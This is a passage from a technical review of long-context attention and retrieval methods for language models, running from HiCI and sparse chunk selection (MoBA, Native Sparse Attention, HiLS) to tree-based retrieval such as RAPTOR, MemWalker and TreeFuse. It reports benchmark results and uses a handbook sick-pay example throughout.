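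The training results are harder to interpret because the global vectors summarise the whole input, including text that a left-to-right model has not yet reached. Zeng and colleagues tested a version that used only the current and earlier segments, on inputs of up to 8,000 tokens in segments of 2,048, and its perplexity differed by at most 0.01. However, each segment still had a summary of itself, which includes the tokens the model is trying to predict. These leaks cannot affect tests with standard attention, such as the ablation, because those tests do not use the summaries. The paper is inconsistent about whether the hierarchy was on for the main perplexity results.

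HiCI's advantage was clearer on retrieval. In a test that hides a random passkey in long filler text, HiCI found the passkey every time up to 32,000 tokens, while LongLoRA's accuracy ranged from 80% to 100%. Between 33,000 and 56,000 tokens, beyond the training length, HiCI's accuracy fell to 40–60% and LongLoRA's to 10–30%, though each length had only ten trials. Another test required models to retrieve a particular topic from a long conversation. At 16,000 tokens, the 13B version of HiCI scored 0.94, compared with 0.86 for LongLoRA and 1.00 for both GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The topics in this test form a list of separate subjects, not a tree.

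HiCI's hierarchy is optional after training. The model can process the prompt with either the hierarchy or standard attention, and it always generates its answer with standard attention. On LongBench, a collection of 21 long-text tasks, the 7B model scored 33.2% without the hierarchy and 32.9% with it, compared with 30.6% for LongLoRA and 44.7% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. HiCI still outscored LongLoRA without the summaries, which suggests that they mainly helped the model learn to use long inputs. On LongBench's synthetic tasks, however, HiCI scored 5.8% and LongLoRA scored 12.0%.

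Little of this comes from saved computation. HiCI was up to 7.5% slower to train than LongLoRA at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. At 100,000 tokens it was 19% faster, but only because it used ten segments where LongLoRA used four. Zeng and colleagues have not tested HiCI on models that already accept 128,000 tokens or more, as most current models do.

With four segments, the 50,000-token handbook would split every 12,500 tokens, regardless of where the chapters end. The two Pay passages would probably fall in the same segment, where their words would compete just as they do in standard attention. If a boundary separated "Sick leave" from its passage on pay, information from the heading could reach the passage only through the four global vectors. The statistics used to compute those vectors don't depend on the order of the summaries. The vectors might contain traces of "Parental", "Sick" and two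 amounts of pay, but the pooling would not record which amount belonged to which kind of leave.

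## Attention that selects chunks before tokens

HiCI gives every token the same four global vectors. Other designs select parts of the text separately for each token. They split the text into chunks, often of 50 to 64 tokens, and give each chunk a summary key. A query scores these keys and then attends only to the tokens in the few highest-scoring chunks. With chunks of 64 tokens, the 50,000-token handbook has about 780 summary keys. A query that keeps 32 chunks makes about 2,800 comparisons instead of 50,000, not counting comparisons with nearby text.

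The saved computation is useless if the summaries lead the query to the wrong chunks. The designs differ mainly in how they build the summaries and how they train the selection.

### Landmark tokens

*Random-Access Infinite Context Length for Transformers* (Mohtashami and Jaggi, 2023) inserts a landmark token after every 50 tokens. The landmark passes through the network like any other token, and its key represents the chunk before it.

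The attention weight on a token in another chunk is the product of two softmax weights. The first is the token's weight in a softmax over that chunk's tokens alone. The second is the weight of the chunk's landmark in a softmax over the landmarks of the other chunks and the tokens in the query's own chunk, so giving more weight to other chunks leaves less for nearby text. If the landmark of the sick-leave chunk gets a weight of 0.6 and the token "6" gets 0.5 within that chunk, the final weight on "6" is 0.3.

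Mohtashami and Jaggi kept every chunk while training on windows of 512 tokens, and selected chunks only when they used the model. On a collection of old books, a model that read 360 tokens per query, including its two best chunks, had a perplexity of 16.23. Standard attention had a perplexity of 16.12 with all 512 tokens and 16.76 with only the last 360. Selecting chunks therefore recovered most of the performance lost by shortening the window. They also fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 512-token windows, after which it found a hidden passkey with high accuracy in texts of up to 32,000 tokens. The original model failed soon after its training length of 2,048 tokens.

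### Selection during training

Two designs from 2025 dropped chunks during training as well, which reduces the compute needed for training and lets the rest of the network adapt to the missing text. *MoBA* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses the simplest summary of a chunk, the average of its keys. Each query attends only to its own chunk and the chunks whose average keys have the largest dot products with the query. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that developed the method, was already using it for long requests to its Kimi models when the paper was published.

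*Native Sparse Attention* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) combines three kinds of attention. A small learned network compresses each 32-token stretch into one summary, with a new stretch starting every 16 tokens, and the query attends to all the summaries. The attention weights on the summaries also give each 64-token chunk a score, and the query attends to the individual tokens of 16 chunks, which are the first chunk, two recent ones and 13 chosen by score. The query also attends to the last 512 tokens. Learned gates weight the three outputs.

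Yuan and colleagues, most of them at DeepSeek, trained a 27-billion-parameter model this way and a matching model with full attention. On LongBench the selective model averaged 0.469 and the full-attention model 0.437. The selective model gained most on questions that require facts from several passages, but did slightly worse at summarising government reports (0.307 against 0.324). On inputs of 64,000 tokens, its attention ran nine times as fast as full attention when processing text and six times as fast when computing gradients. In a separate trial on a 3-billion-parameter model, scoring chunks by a fixed rule gave a higher loss than Native Sparse Attention, which supports the use of learned summaries.

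### Why averaged summaries fail

As in H-Transformer-1D, a query's score with an average key is the average of its scores with the individual keys. Softmax weights depend on the exponentials of the scores, however, so the attention a chunk would receive under full attention is proportional to its chunk mass:

$$Z_{ic} = \sum_{j \in c} e^{s_{ij}}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the attention score between query $i$ and token $j$ of chunk $c$. Three chunks of four tokens show how far the average can stray from the mass:

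| Chunk | Scores | Mass | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 22,029 | 2.5 | 10 |
| B | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 218 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 5, 0, 0, 0 | 151 | 1.25 | 5 |

Chunk A has about 100 times the mass of chunk B, yet ranking by average score puts B above A. Ranking by highest score correctly puts A first but puts C above B, although B has more mass. The average works when all the scores in a chunk are similar, and the maximum works when one score dominates.

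*Optimizing Mixture of Block Attention* (Xiao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reaches a related conclusion using a statistical model of how MoBA selects chunks. MoBA's performance depends critically on how accurately the summaries separate relevant chunks from irrelevant ones. The paper recommends smaller chunks, which leave fewer ordinary tokens to dilute a strong match, and a short convolution that mixes neighbouring keys so that relevant signals cluster together. With both changes, models trained from scratch matched full attention.

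### HiLS: estimating the mass of a chunk

*Hierarchical Sparse Attention Done Right*, which a team led from Tencent published in July 2026, tries to estimate the mass itself. Its design, Hierarchical Landmark Sparse Attention or HiLS, appends a landmark token to every 64-token chunk and uses the landmark's query, $q'_c$, to attend to the chunk's own keys. This gives a weight $p_j$ for each token, and from these weights come a summary key and a correction:

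$$p_j = \frac{e^{q'_c \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}}}{\sum_{m \in c} e^{q'_c \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k}}}, \qquad k'_c = \sum_{j \in c} p_j k_j, \qquad b'_c = -\sum_{j \in c} p_j \ln p_j$$

The correction $b'_c$ is the entropy of the weights. It is zero when one token has all the weight and $\ln 64$, or about 4.2, when all 64 tokens share it equally. A query $i$ then gives the chunk the score

$$\hat{s}_{ic} = \frac{q_i \cdot k'_c}{\sqrt{d_k}} + b'_c \;\approx\; \ln Z_{ic}$$

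The estimate is exact when the query equals the landmark's query. In that case $\ln p_j$ is the token's score minus $\ln Z_{ic}$, so adding the two terms cancels the scores and leaves only $\ln Z_{ic}$. For any other query, the formula approximates an upward-bending curve by its tangent at the landmark's query, so it can only underestimate the mass.

How badly it underestimates depends on whether the landmark weights the tokens that later queries need. The true value of $\ln Z$ is 10.0 for chunk A and 5.39 for chunk B. Since B's scores are all equal, even weights give B's value exactly. The estimate for A varies with the landmark's weights:

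| Landmark's weights on A's tokens | Summary score | Entropy | Estimate for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the token that scores 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Half on that token, half on another | 5 | 0.69 | 5.69 |
| Equal on all four | 2.5 | 1.39 | 3.89 |
| All on another token | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The query chooses A over B in the first two cases and B over A in the others. Equal weights give the average plus a constant, so a landmark that doesn't single out the important word is no better than averaging. A handbook chunk that contains the end of the text on parental pay and the heading "Sick leave" has only one landmark in each head, so that landmark's weights have to suit questions about either kind of leave.

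### Letting the training loss teach selection

MoBA uses chunk scores only to decide which chunks to keep. This is a yes-or-no choice, so a slightly higher score usually doesn't change the output, and training gets no signal about whether the choice was good. In Native Sparse Attention, the model also attends to the chunk summaries, but their scores do not set the weights on the selected tokens.

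HiLS puts the scores into the attention weights. With $\hat{Z}_{ic} = e^{\hat{s}_{ic}}$ as the estimated mass, $K_i$ as the set of selected chunks and $Z_{i,\text{near}}$ as the exact mass of the nearby text, the weight on token $j$ of a selected chunk $c$ is

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \in c} e^{s_{im}}} \times \frac{\hat{Z}_{ic}}{\sum_{c' \in K_i} \hat{Z}_{ic'} + Z_{i,\text{near}}}$$

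The left-hand factor divides a chunk's attention among its tokens, and the right-hand factor divides the total among the chunks. Suppose the query about sick pay selects both Pay chunks, with estimated masses of 300 for sick leave and 100 for parental leave, and the nearby text has a mass of 100. The sick-leave chunk gets 300/500, or 60% of the attention. If more weight on this chunk would have made the correct next word more likely, the gradient adjusts the landmark and the keys to raise $\hat{Z}$. The ordinary next-word prediction loss therefore trains the selection, with no separate target. Chunks the query did not select receive no such correction, which the paper lists as a limitation.

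HiLS also applies a small learned adjustment to the query before comparing it with summaries, because summary keys differ from ordinary token keys. It replaces RoPE with HoPE, which keeps only the rotations that complete a full turn within the training length and gives the other pairs of numbers no position. HoPE drops the slower rotations because at long distances they would reach angles that never occurred in training.

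### Retrieval beyond the training length

The HiLS team trained models with 345 million parameters on inputs of 8,000 tokens and tested them on RULER, a collection of synthetic retrieval tasks. One task hides a single fact in the text. Variable tracking hides a chain of assignments that the model has to follow for up to two steps. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Attention | Single fact, 8K | Variable tracking, 8K | Single fact, 128K | Variable tracking, 128K |
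|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, with RoPE | 100 | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Full, with HoPE | 100 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Native Sparse Attention | 49 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Chunks chosen by exact mass | 100 | 23 | 46 | 0 |
| HiLS with averaged keys | 92 | 29 | 55 | 1 |
| HiLS | 100 | 72 | 99 | 61 |

At four million tokens, 512 times the training length, HiLS still found a single fact 96% of the time. It retrieved two of six facts in the right order 89% of the time and tracked variables 43% of the time.

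HiLS did better than selecting chunks by their exact attention mass, even though its scores only estimate that mass. Its developers suggest that full attention is a noisy basis for choosing chunks, because the small weights on irrelevant tokens add up in a long text, as in the softmax arithmetic for ordinary filler. The learned scores can ignore some of that noise.

Chunk selection is only part of why HiLS works on longer inputs. With RoPE in place of HoPE, HiLS found nothing at 16,000 tokens, and full attention with HoPE found nothing at 128,000. Without the query adjustment, accuracy on a single fact fell to 39% at 512,000 tokens. The tests also favour models that copy exact strings, and 5% of the training samples had been converted into tasks of the same kind, so high scores are a poor guide to performance on questions that share no words with the evidence.

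Native Sparse Attention's 49% is far below the perfect needle scores that Yuan and colleagues reported at 64,000 tokens. Their model was about 80 times larger, and the HiLS team argues that large models can make up for poor selection because they carry more information forward.

To convert an existing model, the team took Olmo 3, an open model with seven billion parameters. In every group of four layers, three already attended only to nearby text, and HiLS replaced full attention in the fourth. They trained the result on 50 billion more tokens, in inputs of 8,000. For comparison, they gave the original design the same extra training and the same shortened local windows:

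| Test | Full attention in every fourth layer | HiLS in every fourth layer |
|---|---|---|
| RULER, 8K tokens | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| RULER, 128K tokens | 0.0 | 94.7 |
| LongBench | 28.0 | 33.2 |
| Average of 11 general tests | 43.2 | 43.4 |
| MMLU exam questions | 59.1 | 56.6 |

YaRN, a method that stretches RoPE to longer inputs, raised the comparison model's LongBench score to 31.7, so HiLS beat this sensible alternative by 1.5 points. The conversion kept the average score on general tests but lowered accuracy on MMLU somewhat.

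HiLS saves more time on longer inputs. In the 345-million-parameter model, full attention was faster below about 16,000 tokens because selecting chunks also takes time. At 512,000 tokens, HiLS took 5.0 seconds to process the input, compared with 67.0 for full attention, and 5.5 milliseconds to generate each token, compared with 85.9. Its computation still grows with the square of the length, though much more slowly than full attention's, because it scores every summary for every query, and there are about 62,500 summaries at four million tokens.

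### A pyramid that exists only in training

The designs so far have two levels, chunks and tokens, but *Long Context Pre-Training with Lighthouse Attention* (Peng, Ghosh and Quesnelle, 2026) uses several. Each level above the tokens averages the queries, keys and values of a few neighbouring entries in the level below. With four levels and groups of four, an entry at the top covers 64 tokens. The method keeps the whole top level, so every part of the text is represented, and adds a limited number of finer entries where it estimates that detail will be useful. It then runs standard attention on this mix and sends each entry's output back to the positions it covers, shifted so that no token receives information from later tokens.

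For a million tokens, the mixture can have about 65,000 entries, which cuts the number of comparisons by a factor of about 240. The basic version selects entries by the length of their query or key vectors, regardless of which token is attending. It would therefore show the same passages in detail for a question about sick pay as for a question about expenses. A version that needs more compute scores entries by comparing queries with keys.

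Peng and colleagues use Lighthouse for most of training and then switch to full attention. *Lighthouse Attention*, written by the method's developers at Nous Research, reports results for models with 530 million parameters and inputs of 98,000 tokens. The models trained for 16,000 steps, using Lighthouse with the more compute-intensive scoring for the first 10,000 to 12,000. The loss jumped by 1.12 to 1.57 nats at the switch and recovered within about 1,500 steps. It ended at 0.698 to 0.710, compared with 0.724 for full attention throughout, and training took 215 to 228 GPU-hours instead of 303.

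The finished models contain no hierarchy. Lighthouse cannot generate text one token at a time, because it averages queries that must all be present at once. It reduces the compute needed for training, and the network evidently learned to use full attention well from text it had mostly processed in averaged form.

### What open-weight models use

A survey by Tan and colleagues, which closed on September 22, 2026, lists the attention designs of 59 model releases from 14 families. It covers publicly documented designs, so Claude, GPT and Gemini are absent. None of the 59 entries lists Landmark Attention, MoBA, Native Sparse Attention or HiLS, though one Kimi model's design is undisclosed. Related methods are common. The survey also examines eleven of the highest-scoring open-weight models:

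| How the model reads distant text | Models |
|---|---|
| Full attention in every layer | K2-Horizon |
| Full attention in some layers, with local or recurrent layers between them | Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-2.4T, Qwen3.8-27B, MiMo-V2.6-Pro |
| DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which selects individual tokens, or a variant | GLM-5.3, GLM-5.3-Flash |
| Selects chunks, then reads their tokens | MiniMax-M3, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
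| Selects chunks and reads compressed versions of them | DeepSeek-V4 Pro, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |

Five of the eleven therefore keep full attention in at least some layers and do not select by content. MiniMax-M3 selects chunks in 57 of its 60 layers and uses full attention in the other three.

MiniMax-M3 and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next come closest to the two-level plan but score chunks differently. MiniMax-M3 scores every earlier token with a lightweight index and gives each chunk its highest token score. This avoids diluting a single strong match but requires scanning the whole text. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next shortens the scan by averaging the index keys within each small chunk before scoring. In both, the index learns to reproduce the main attention's weights, whereas HiLS learns from the word-prediction loss. LongCat-2.0, which is not among the eleven, first finds promising chunks and then selects single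 tokens inside them.

Mixed designs rose from 9 of 25 entries in 2024 and 2025 to 17 of 27 in 2026. The list shows that models near the top of the open-weight field can do without full attention in most layers. It cannot show which attention design works best because, as Tan and colleagues point out, a model's ranking also depends on its size and training.

### Whether selected chunks follow topics

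The developers present these methods mainly as ways to cut computation and memory. Like HiCI's segments, their chunks have a fixed length and can cross section boundaries. The summaries form a flat list, except in Lighthouse's pyramid, which also groups text by position. The summaries don't record which chunks belong to the same chapter.

Chunk selection could still follow topics, because the scores depend on content. Yuan and colleagues plotted the attention of a trained full-attention model and found that neighbouring keys often received similar weights. They suggest that adjacent tokens may share a semantic relation to the query, without specifying the relation. In the converted Olmo model, 93% of the chunks selected for a group of 16 adjacent tokens had also been selected for the previous group. This overlap would occur if the topic stayed the same, but also if the model selected the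 same few chunks whatever the topic.

Even good chunk selection would probably not be enough to answer the sick-pay question. With room for 32 chunks, a query about full pay would probably select both Pay passages. Selection removes the least similar text but keeps the similar, competing passages that hurt performance most in Liu's tests. As in full attention, the right answer then depends on whether the passages' vectors include information from their headings.

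Choosing chunks by meaning with a separate model has the same weakness. *MATCH* (Ma, Lo and colleagues, 2026) uses a sentence-embedding model to find 128-token chunks that resemble the text just before each token, and lets the token attend to them. This raised the LongBench scores of models with restricted attention, by up to 15.1 points on the synthetic tasks. But the two Pay passages would have almost identical embeddings unless each shared a chunk with its heading.

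To find out whether selection follows topics, researchers could record which chunks each query selects in documents with known headings. They would compare how often a query selects chunks from its own section with how often it selects chunks from other sections that are equally distant and share as many words with it. If selection followed nested topics, a query in the sick-leave section would select that section's chunks most often, other chunks on leave less often, and chunks on expenses least. Researchers could then test whether headings cause this pattern by swapping the headings "Sick leave" and "Parental leave" while leaving both passages in place. If they do, a query about illness should now favour the passage on parental leave.

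A separate experiment is needed to test whether chunks should match the document's sections. Researchers could train one model with chunks that end at section breaks and another with the same chunk lengths in shuffled order. If the two models performed equally well, the benefit of selecting chunks would not depend on that match.

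## Outlines and summary trees that choose what the model reads

Other methods leave attention unchanged and use a tree outside the model to organise the text. A system can search the tree for passages that match a question, let a model walk through it step by step, or place the tree in the prompt beside the text.

Some trees copy the document's headings, while others group passages by similarity and may not match the author's outline. This difference matters more for the employee's question than how the system uses the tree, because only the headings separate sick leave from parental leave.

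Several of these methods date from when long documents did not fit into a model's input. The best current models accept a million tokens, so a tree is now worth building only if it gives better answers than the full text, or equally good ones at lower cost.

### Searching a tree of summaries

Ordinary retrieval systems cut a text into chunks and give the model the chunks closest to the question. Sarthi, Abdullah and colleagues (2024), in *RAPTOR*, point out that this fails on questions such as "How did Cinderella reach her happy ending?", because no short passage of the fairy tale contains the answer. Their system adds summaries to the chunks:

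1. It splits the text into chunks of about 100 tokens, keeping sentences whole, and computes an embedding vector for each chunk.
2. It groups chunks that have similar vectors.
3. A language model writes a summary of each group, and the system computes a vector for the summary.
4. The system treats the summaries as new chunks and repeats steps 2 and 3 until no further grouping is possible.

The grouping assumes that the vectors come from a mixture of $K$ overlapping clouds:

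$$p(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \, \mathcal{N}(x;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of cloud $k$, and $\mathcal{N}$ is a normal distribution with centre $\mu_k$ and spread $\Sigma_k$. A chunk can belong to several clouds, so a passage on sick pay could contribute to both a summary about pay and one about illness.

Sarthi and colleagues tried two ways of searching the tree. One keeps the top-level summaries closest to the question, then repeats the comparison among the nodes below them, level by level. The other uses the tree's summaries but ignores its branches, comparing the question with every summary and chunk at once. On 20 documents from QASPER, a set of questions about language-processing papers, searching everything at once did consistently better. They suggest this is because descending the tree returns the same mix of general and detailed text, whatever the question needs.

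The table shows results with and without the summaries for three search methods, with the same three-billion-parameter model writing the answers. QuALITY consists of multiple-choice questions on texts of about 5,000 tokens:

| Search method | QuALITY accuracy, chunks only | QuALITY accuracy, with tree | QASPER F1, chunks only | QASPER F1, with tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT (embeddings) | 54.9 | 56.6 | 36.2 | 36.7 |
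| DPR (embeddings) | 53.1 | 54.7 | 31.7 | 32.2 |
| BM25 (keywords) | 49.9 | 52.1 | 26.5 | 27.0 |

RAPTOR's gains are consistent but small. With GPT-4 writing the answers, it scored 82.6% on QuALITY, compared with an earlier record of 62.3%, but much of that jump probably came from GPT-4, since the earlier system used a far smaller model. On one story, searching all three levels of its summary tree raised accuracy from 57.9% to 73.7%, or from 11 to 14 right answers out of 19.

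RAPTOR groups text by similarity, so it would probably put the two Pay passages together. Their summary might state that employees on leave receive full pay for 6 or 12 weeks, without specifying which period applies to which kind of leave. The original chunks stay searchable, but a 100-token chunk contains the words "Sick leave" only if that heading is just above the passage.

Gwern Branwen's *Hierarchical Embeddings for Text Search* proposes a tree that takes less computation to build and needs no written summaries. The method computes a vector for every paragraph, orders the vectors so that neighbours are similar, and cuts the list where neighbours differ most. The number of clusters is the square root of the number of paragraphs, so a document with 100 paragraphs gets 10. The method then averages the vectors in each cluster and repeats the procedure on the averages, giving about 3 clusters,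 then 2, then the whole document.

Branwen would search this tree for the best documents first, then the best clusters inside them, then the best paragraphs, to limit the scope of each comparison. Many papers end with nearly identical concluding paragraphs, so a search over all paragraphs would return hundreds of them, while a search inside one document would return at most one.

This seems to conflict with RAPTOR's result, but Branwen wants a list of suggested reading without duplicates, while RAPTOR looks for text that answers a question. The proposal reports no experiments. Averaging could hide a single sentence on illness in a long chapter, as it could in H-Transformer-1D. Branwen expects the search would have to accept loose matches at the top and become stricter further down.

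### Walking down the branches

*Walking Down the Memory Maze* (Chen, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2023) presents MemWalker, a system that lets the model itself choose the branch. MemWalker cuts a text into segments of about 1,000 tokens, summarises each one, and then repeatedly summarises groups of up to eight summaries until only one, the root, remains. The 50,000-token handbook would have 50 segments under 7 group summaries. To answer a question, the model would read the 7 group summaries, choose one, read the summaries below it, choose again, and read one segment.

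If the segment does not contain the answer, the model can return to the level above. One question asks why a Martian called Ro changed his mind about whether the people of Mars were backward. The model first opened a segment in which Ro prepares to fight a rat-like tribe. It found nothing relevant there, so it went back up and found the answer in another segment.

The model also keeps the summaries it has passed through as working memory. Without them, accuracy fell by 5% to 13%. In the handbook, this memory could serve as a heading, because a summary that mentions sick leave would still be available when the model read the passage on pay.

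Chen and colleagues tested MemWalker with a 70-billion-parameter model that could take in only 4,096 tokens. On QuALITY texts longer than 8,000 tokens, MemWalker scored 73.6%, compared with 64.8% for ordinary retrieval and 72.5% for giving the model as much of the end of the text as would fit. Across all the QuALITY questions, giving the model the end of the text worked better than MemWalker (70.1% against 67.4%). MemWalker's lead over truncation was larger on long government reports, where it scored 60.4% and the best truncation method scored 56.3%.

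The model went back up the tree on 15% to 19% of questions and answered 60% to 79% of those correctly, depending on the dataset. These figures include only the wrong turns that the model detected. Errors also compound with depth. A model that chose the right branch nine times in ten would make three right choices in a row only 73% of the time. A 13-billion-parameter model reached 39.6% on QuALITY, and it did better when the prompt did not require it to explain its choices.

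*ReadAgent*, a rival system, rereads selected pages and doesn't use a tree. The paper that introduced it, *A Human-Inspired Reading Agent with Gist Memory of Very Long Contexts* (2024), reports 66.73% on QuALITY for its own version of MemWalker. It argues that a model that has reached the first leaf may have difficulty climbing back to the root and descending to the last leaf.

Haghifam, He and colleagues (2026), in *H²MT*, replace the written summaries with vectors. Their system uses the document's own headings where it has them, and stores one vector per heading that combines the section's text with the vectors of its subsections. A question then descends from the root. At each section, the system gives every subsection $u$ the score

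$$s(u \mid q) = \frac{(W_q\, q)\cdot(W_k\, m_u)}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

where $q$ is the question's vector, $m_u$ is the stored vector, $d_h$ is the length of the projected vectors, and $W_q$ and $W_k$ are learned matrices. This is the attention score applied to sections. The system keeps the best few subsections under each parent and gives the model their vectors instead of their text.

On QASPER, choosing branches this way scored 31.3 on ROUGE-L, compared with 30.6 when the model received every stored vector. Choosing branches therefore improved the answers only slightly, although it roughly halved the number of vectors. A single vector may also blur the difference between 6 and 12 weeks, which is the detail the employee needs.

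### Reading every branch in order

A system can also read the whole tree and combine what it finds, instead of choosing one path. *ToM* (Tree-oriented MapReduce; Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) first selects the chunks closest to the question. A small model then arranges each chunk into headings and subheadings, and the system groups and summarises these small trees into higher levels, as RAPTOR does.

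The main model works from the bottom up. For each node, it writes down the key information, its reasoning, a provisional answer and its confidence. It then compares the results from sibling nodes, resolves any conflicts, and passes the outcome to their parent. In the handbook, the model might get "12 weeks" from one Pay node and "6 weeks" from the other. If the tree has kept the two nodes under their own headings, the model can resolve the conflict when it compares them at "Leave".

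On 100 multiple-choice questions about books averaging 184,000 tokens, GPT-4o answered 85% correctly with ToM. It scored 45% when given as much of the text as it could accept, 65% with ordinary retrieval, and 72% with LongAgent, which reads chunks separately and then holds a discussion among several model instances. Removing the upper levels of ToM's tree lowered accuracy by six points and removing the confidence estimates lowered it by seven, so comparing the provisional answers mattered about as much as the higher summaries.

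Gu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *TreeAgent*, published in November, improve systems that read a long input piece by piece and keep notes in a memory of limited size. Such systems usually cut the input every few thousand tokens, which can separate a value from its label. TreeAgent changes three things:

- It cuts the input along its own hierarchy, keeping whole branches together where they fit.
- It labels each piece with its path from the root.
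- It saves the memory after each piece. When it reaches the last piece of a larger section, it retrieves notes from the saved memories of the subsections by matching words in the question.

Keeping branches whole can leave pieces half empty and so increase their number. Suppose the ordinary limit is $C$ tokens. Gu and colleagues prove that raising the limit to $2C-1$ is enough to prevent this for a row of neighbouring sections that each fit within the new limit. If two neighbouring pieces could not merge, together they hold at least $2C$ tokens. On average they are therefore as full as ordinary pieces, and for a total of $W$ tokens the number of pieces satisfies

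$$N(2C-1) \le \left\lceil \frac{W}{C} \right\rceil$$

No smaller limit gives this guarantee. For example, with $C = 5{,}000$ and a limit of 9,998, a row of 10,000 sections that alternate between 4,999 and 5,000 tokens could not be paired, because any two neighbors total 9,999 tokens. The system would need 10,000 pieces, one more than if it cut the same text every 5,000 tokens.

Gu and colleagues tested TreeAgent with four existing memory systems, built on models of four to seven billion parameters, on inputs of 8,000 to one million tokens. The inputs were web pages, program code and data files, whose tags, brackets or indentation mark the hierarchy exactly. The questions asked for values from particular records, counts, or the largest value. Averaged over all systems and formats, the scores were:

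| Version | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Cuts at a fixed length | 39.49 |
| Cuts along the hierarchy | 41.35 |
| Cuts along the hierarchy, with paths | 41.70 |
| Full TreeAgent, with links to earlier memory | 43.10 |

The paths contributed only 0.35 of the total gain of 3.61 percentage points, which is weaker support for labelled headings than the total suggests. However, a record in a data file often contains its own name, so it needs a path less than a passage headed "Pay" does. The gain ranged from 0.85 points for one memory system to 6.35 for another. TreeAgent made 4% to 8% more calls to the model, but the number of tokens read changed little.

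### Handing over passages with their headings

*Rethinking Retrieval in the Long-Context Era* (Xu, Liao and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether selecting parts of a document still helps when the whole document fits in the model's context window. In their system, TreeFuse, a 35-billion-parameter model reads the document once and writes a tree. Each node has a title, a summary, a list of facts and a link to its own section of the original text, excluding subsections.

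For each question, the same model rates every node from 0 to 10 using these descriptions and the node's place in the tree. Separately, BM25 scores the sentences of the original text, and each node takes the score of its best sentence. TreeFuse keeps the nodes that pass either test, $S(q)$, and adds all their ancestors:

$$\tilde{R}(q) = S(q) \;\cup \bigcup_{n \in S(q)} \text{ancestors}(n)$$

The answering model receives the original text of these nodes, arranged as a tree. The summaries help select text but do not replace it.

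The employee's question, "How many weeks of full pay do I get if I am ill?", shows what the ancestors add. The ratings below are invented for illustration, with a cut-off of 7:

| Section | Rating | Word match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 4 | Weak | Kept as an ancestor |
| Parental leave | 2 | None | Kept as an ancestor |
| Pay, under parental leave | 3 | Strong | Kept for its words |
| Sick leave | 8 | None | Kept for its rating |
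| Pay, under sick leave | 10 | Strong | Kept for both |
| Expenses | 0 | None | Dropped |

BM25 scores the two Pay passages equally, so TreeFuse keeps both. If a system returned only the passages, they would seem to conflict, since one lists 12 weeks of pay and the other 6. TreeFuse returns each passage under its own path, "Leave, Parental leave, Pay" or "Leave, Sick leave, Pay", so they no longer look like Liu's conflicting codes for the same river. The path puts a heading that was pages away in the handbook just above the text it applies to.

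Four models answered questions from three LongBench tasks, either with the full text or with TreeFuse's selection. The scores measure word overlap with the reference answer, averaged over the models:

| Task | Full text | TreeFuse |
|---|---|---|
| Qasper (scientific papers) | 49.26 | 50.25 |
| HotpotQA (facts from several articles) | 69.51 | 71.23 |
| 2WikiMQA (facts from several articles) | 70.63 | 73.09 |

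The average gain was 1.72 points, with 58.55% less text. Kimi-K2.6 gained 3.77 points, which accounted for more than half of the total gain, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 0.44. On LaRA, a collection of questions about books, papers and financial reports, accuracy barely changed (80.59% against 80.17%), with 43.87% less text. The five other selection and compression methods, including one that retrieves from a hierarchy of chunks, all averaged below the full text on every task.

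Xu, Liao and colleagues also removed parts of the system and measured the average on the two tasks that combine several articles, using Qwen3.8-Max:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| TreeFuse | 81.12 |
| Ratings without word matching | 80.28 |
| Full text | 79.94 |
| Tree built in three stages | 78.90 |
| Same sections without the hierarchy | 77.50 |
| Fixed chunks of 200 tokens | 76.12 |
| Word matching without ratings | 74.96 |

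Without the hierarchy, TreeFuse did worse than using the full text, which is the best evidence among these methods that the tree itself matters. But removing the hierarchy also changed how the model rated sections and which text it selected, so the 3.62-point difference may not come only from showing the answering model a tree. Both tasks also use separate encyclopedia articles, so a tree that only kept the articles apart might have produced much of the gain.

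### Headings in the prompt

A prompt can also list headings for sections whose text the model has not yet been given. *Equipping Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models with Document Structure Awareness* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) does this in a method called RDR². An ordinary search first finds a few relevant passages. A router model then receives all the headings of the document that contains them, but the text of only the sections around those passages. It can select a passage, open the section under a promising heading, or stop.

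The researchers trained the router, an eight-billion-parameter model, on 23,827 examples of such decisions. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions, final answers contained 45.3% of the expected facts with the router and 40.9% with ordinary retrieval. A router that saw only the retrieved passages, without the headings, reached 41.3%, so nearly all of the gain depended on the structure. A router that saw the headings but could not open new sections reached 42.5%, so part of the gain came from opening them.

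When the router could not stop, the selected text contained more of the expected facts but grew from 104 to 176 words, and the answer score fell to 42.9%. This fits the pattern from long inputs, where extra text can hurt answers more than the evidence it adds helps them.

Kumar, Pulivarthi and colleagues (2026), in *STAIR (STructure Aware Information Retriever)*, published in September, put a book's whole table of contents in the prompt but none of its text. The model has to name the lowest-level section that answers a question. It learns the text beforehand by training on questions paired with the right sections, so its weights have to supply what the prompt leaves out. The benchmark, SearchTome, covers 18 textbooks in six fields, with about 103,000 test questions that a language model wrote from the books' paragraphs. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the first answer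 was the right section:

| Method | Right section first (%) |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B with the table of contents, untuned | 13.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, untuned | 45.6 |
| BM25 search of the sections' text | 59.5 |
| Embedding search of the sections' text | 68.7 |
| Mistral 7B, tuned without the table of contents | 76.9 |
| Mistral 7B, tuned with the table of contents (STAIR) | 82.6 |

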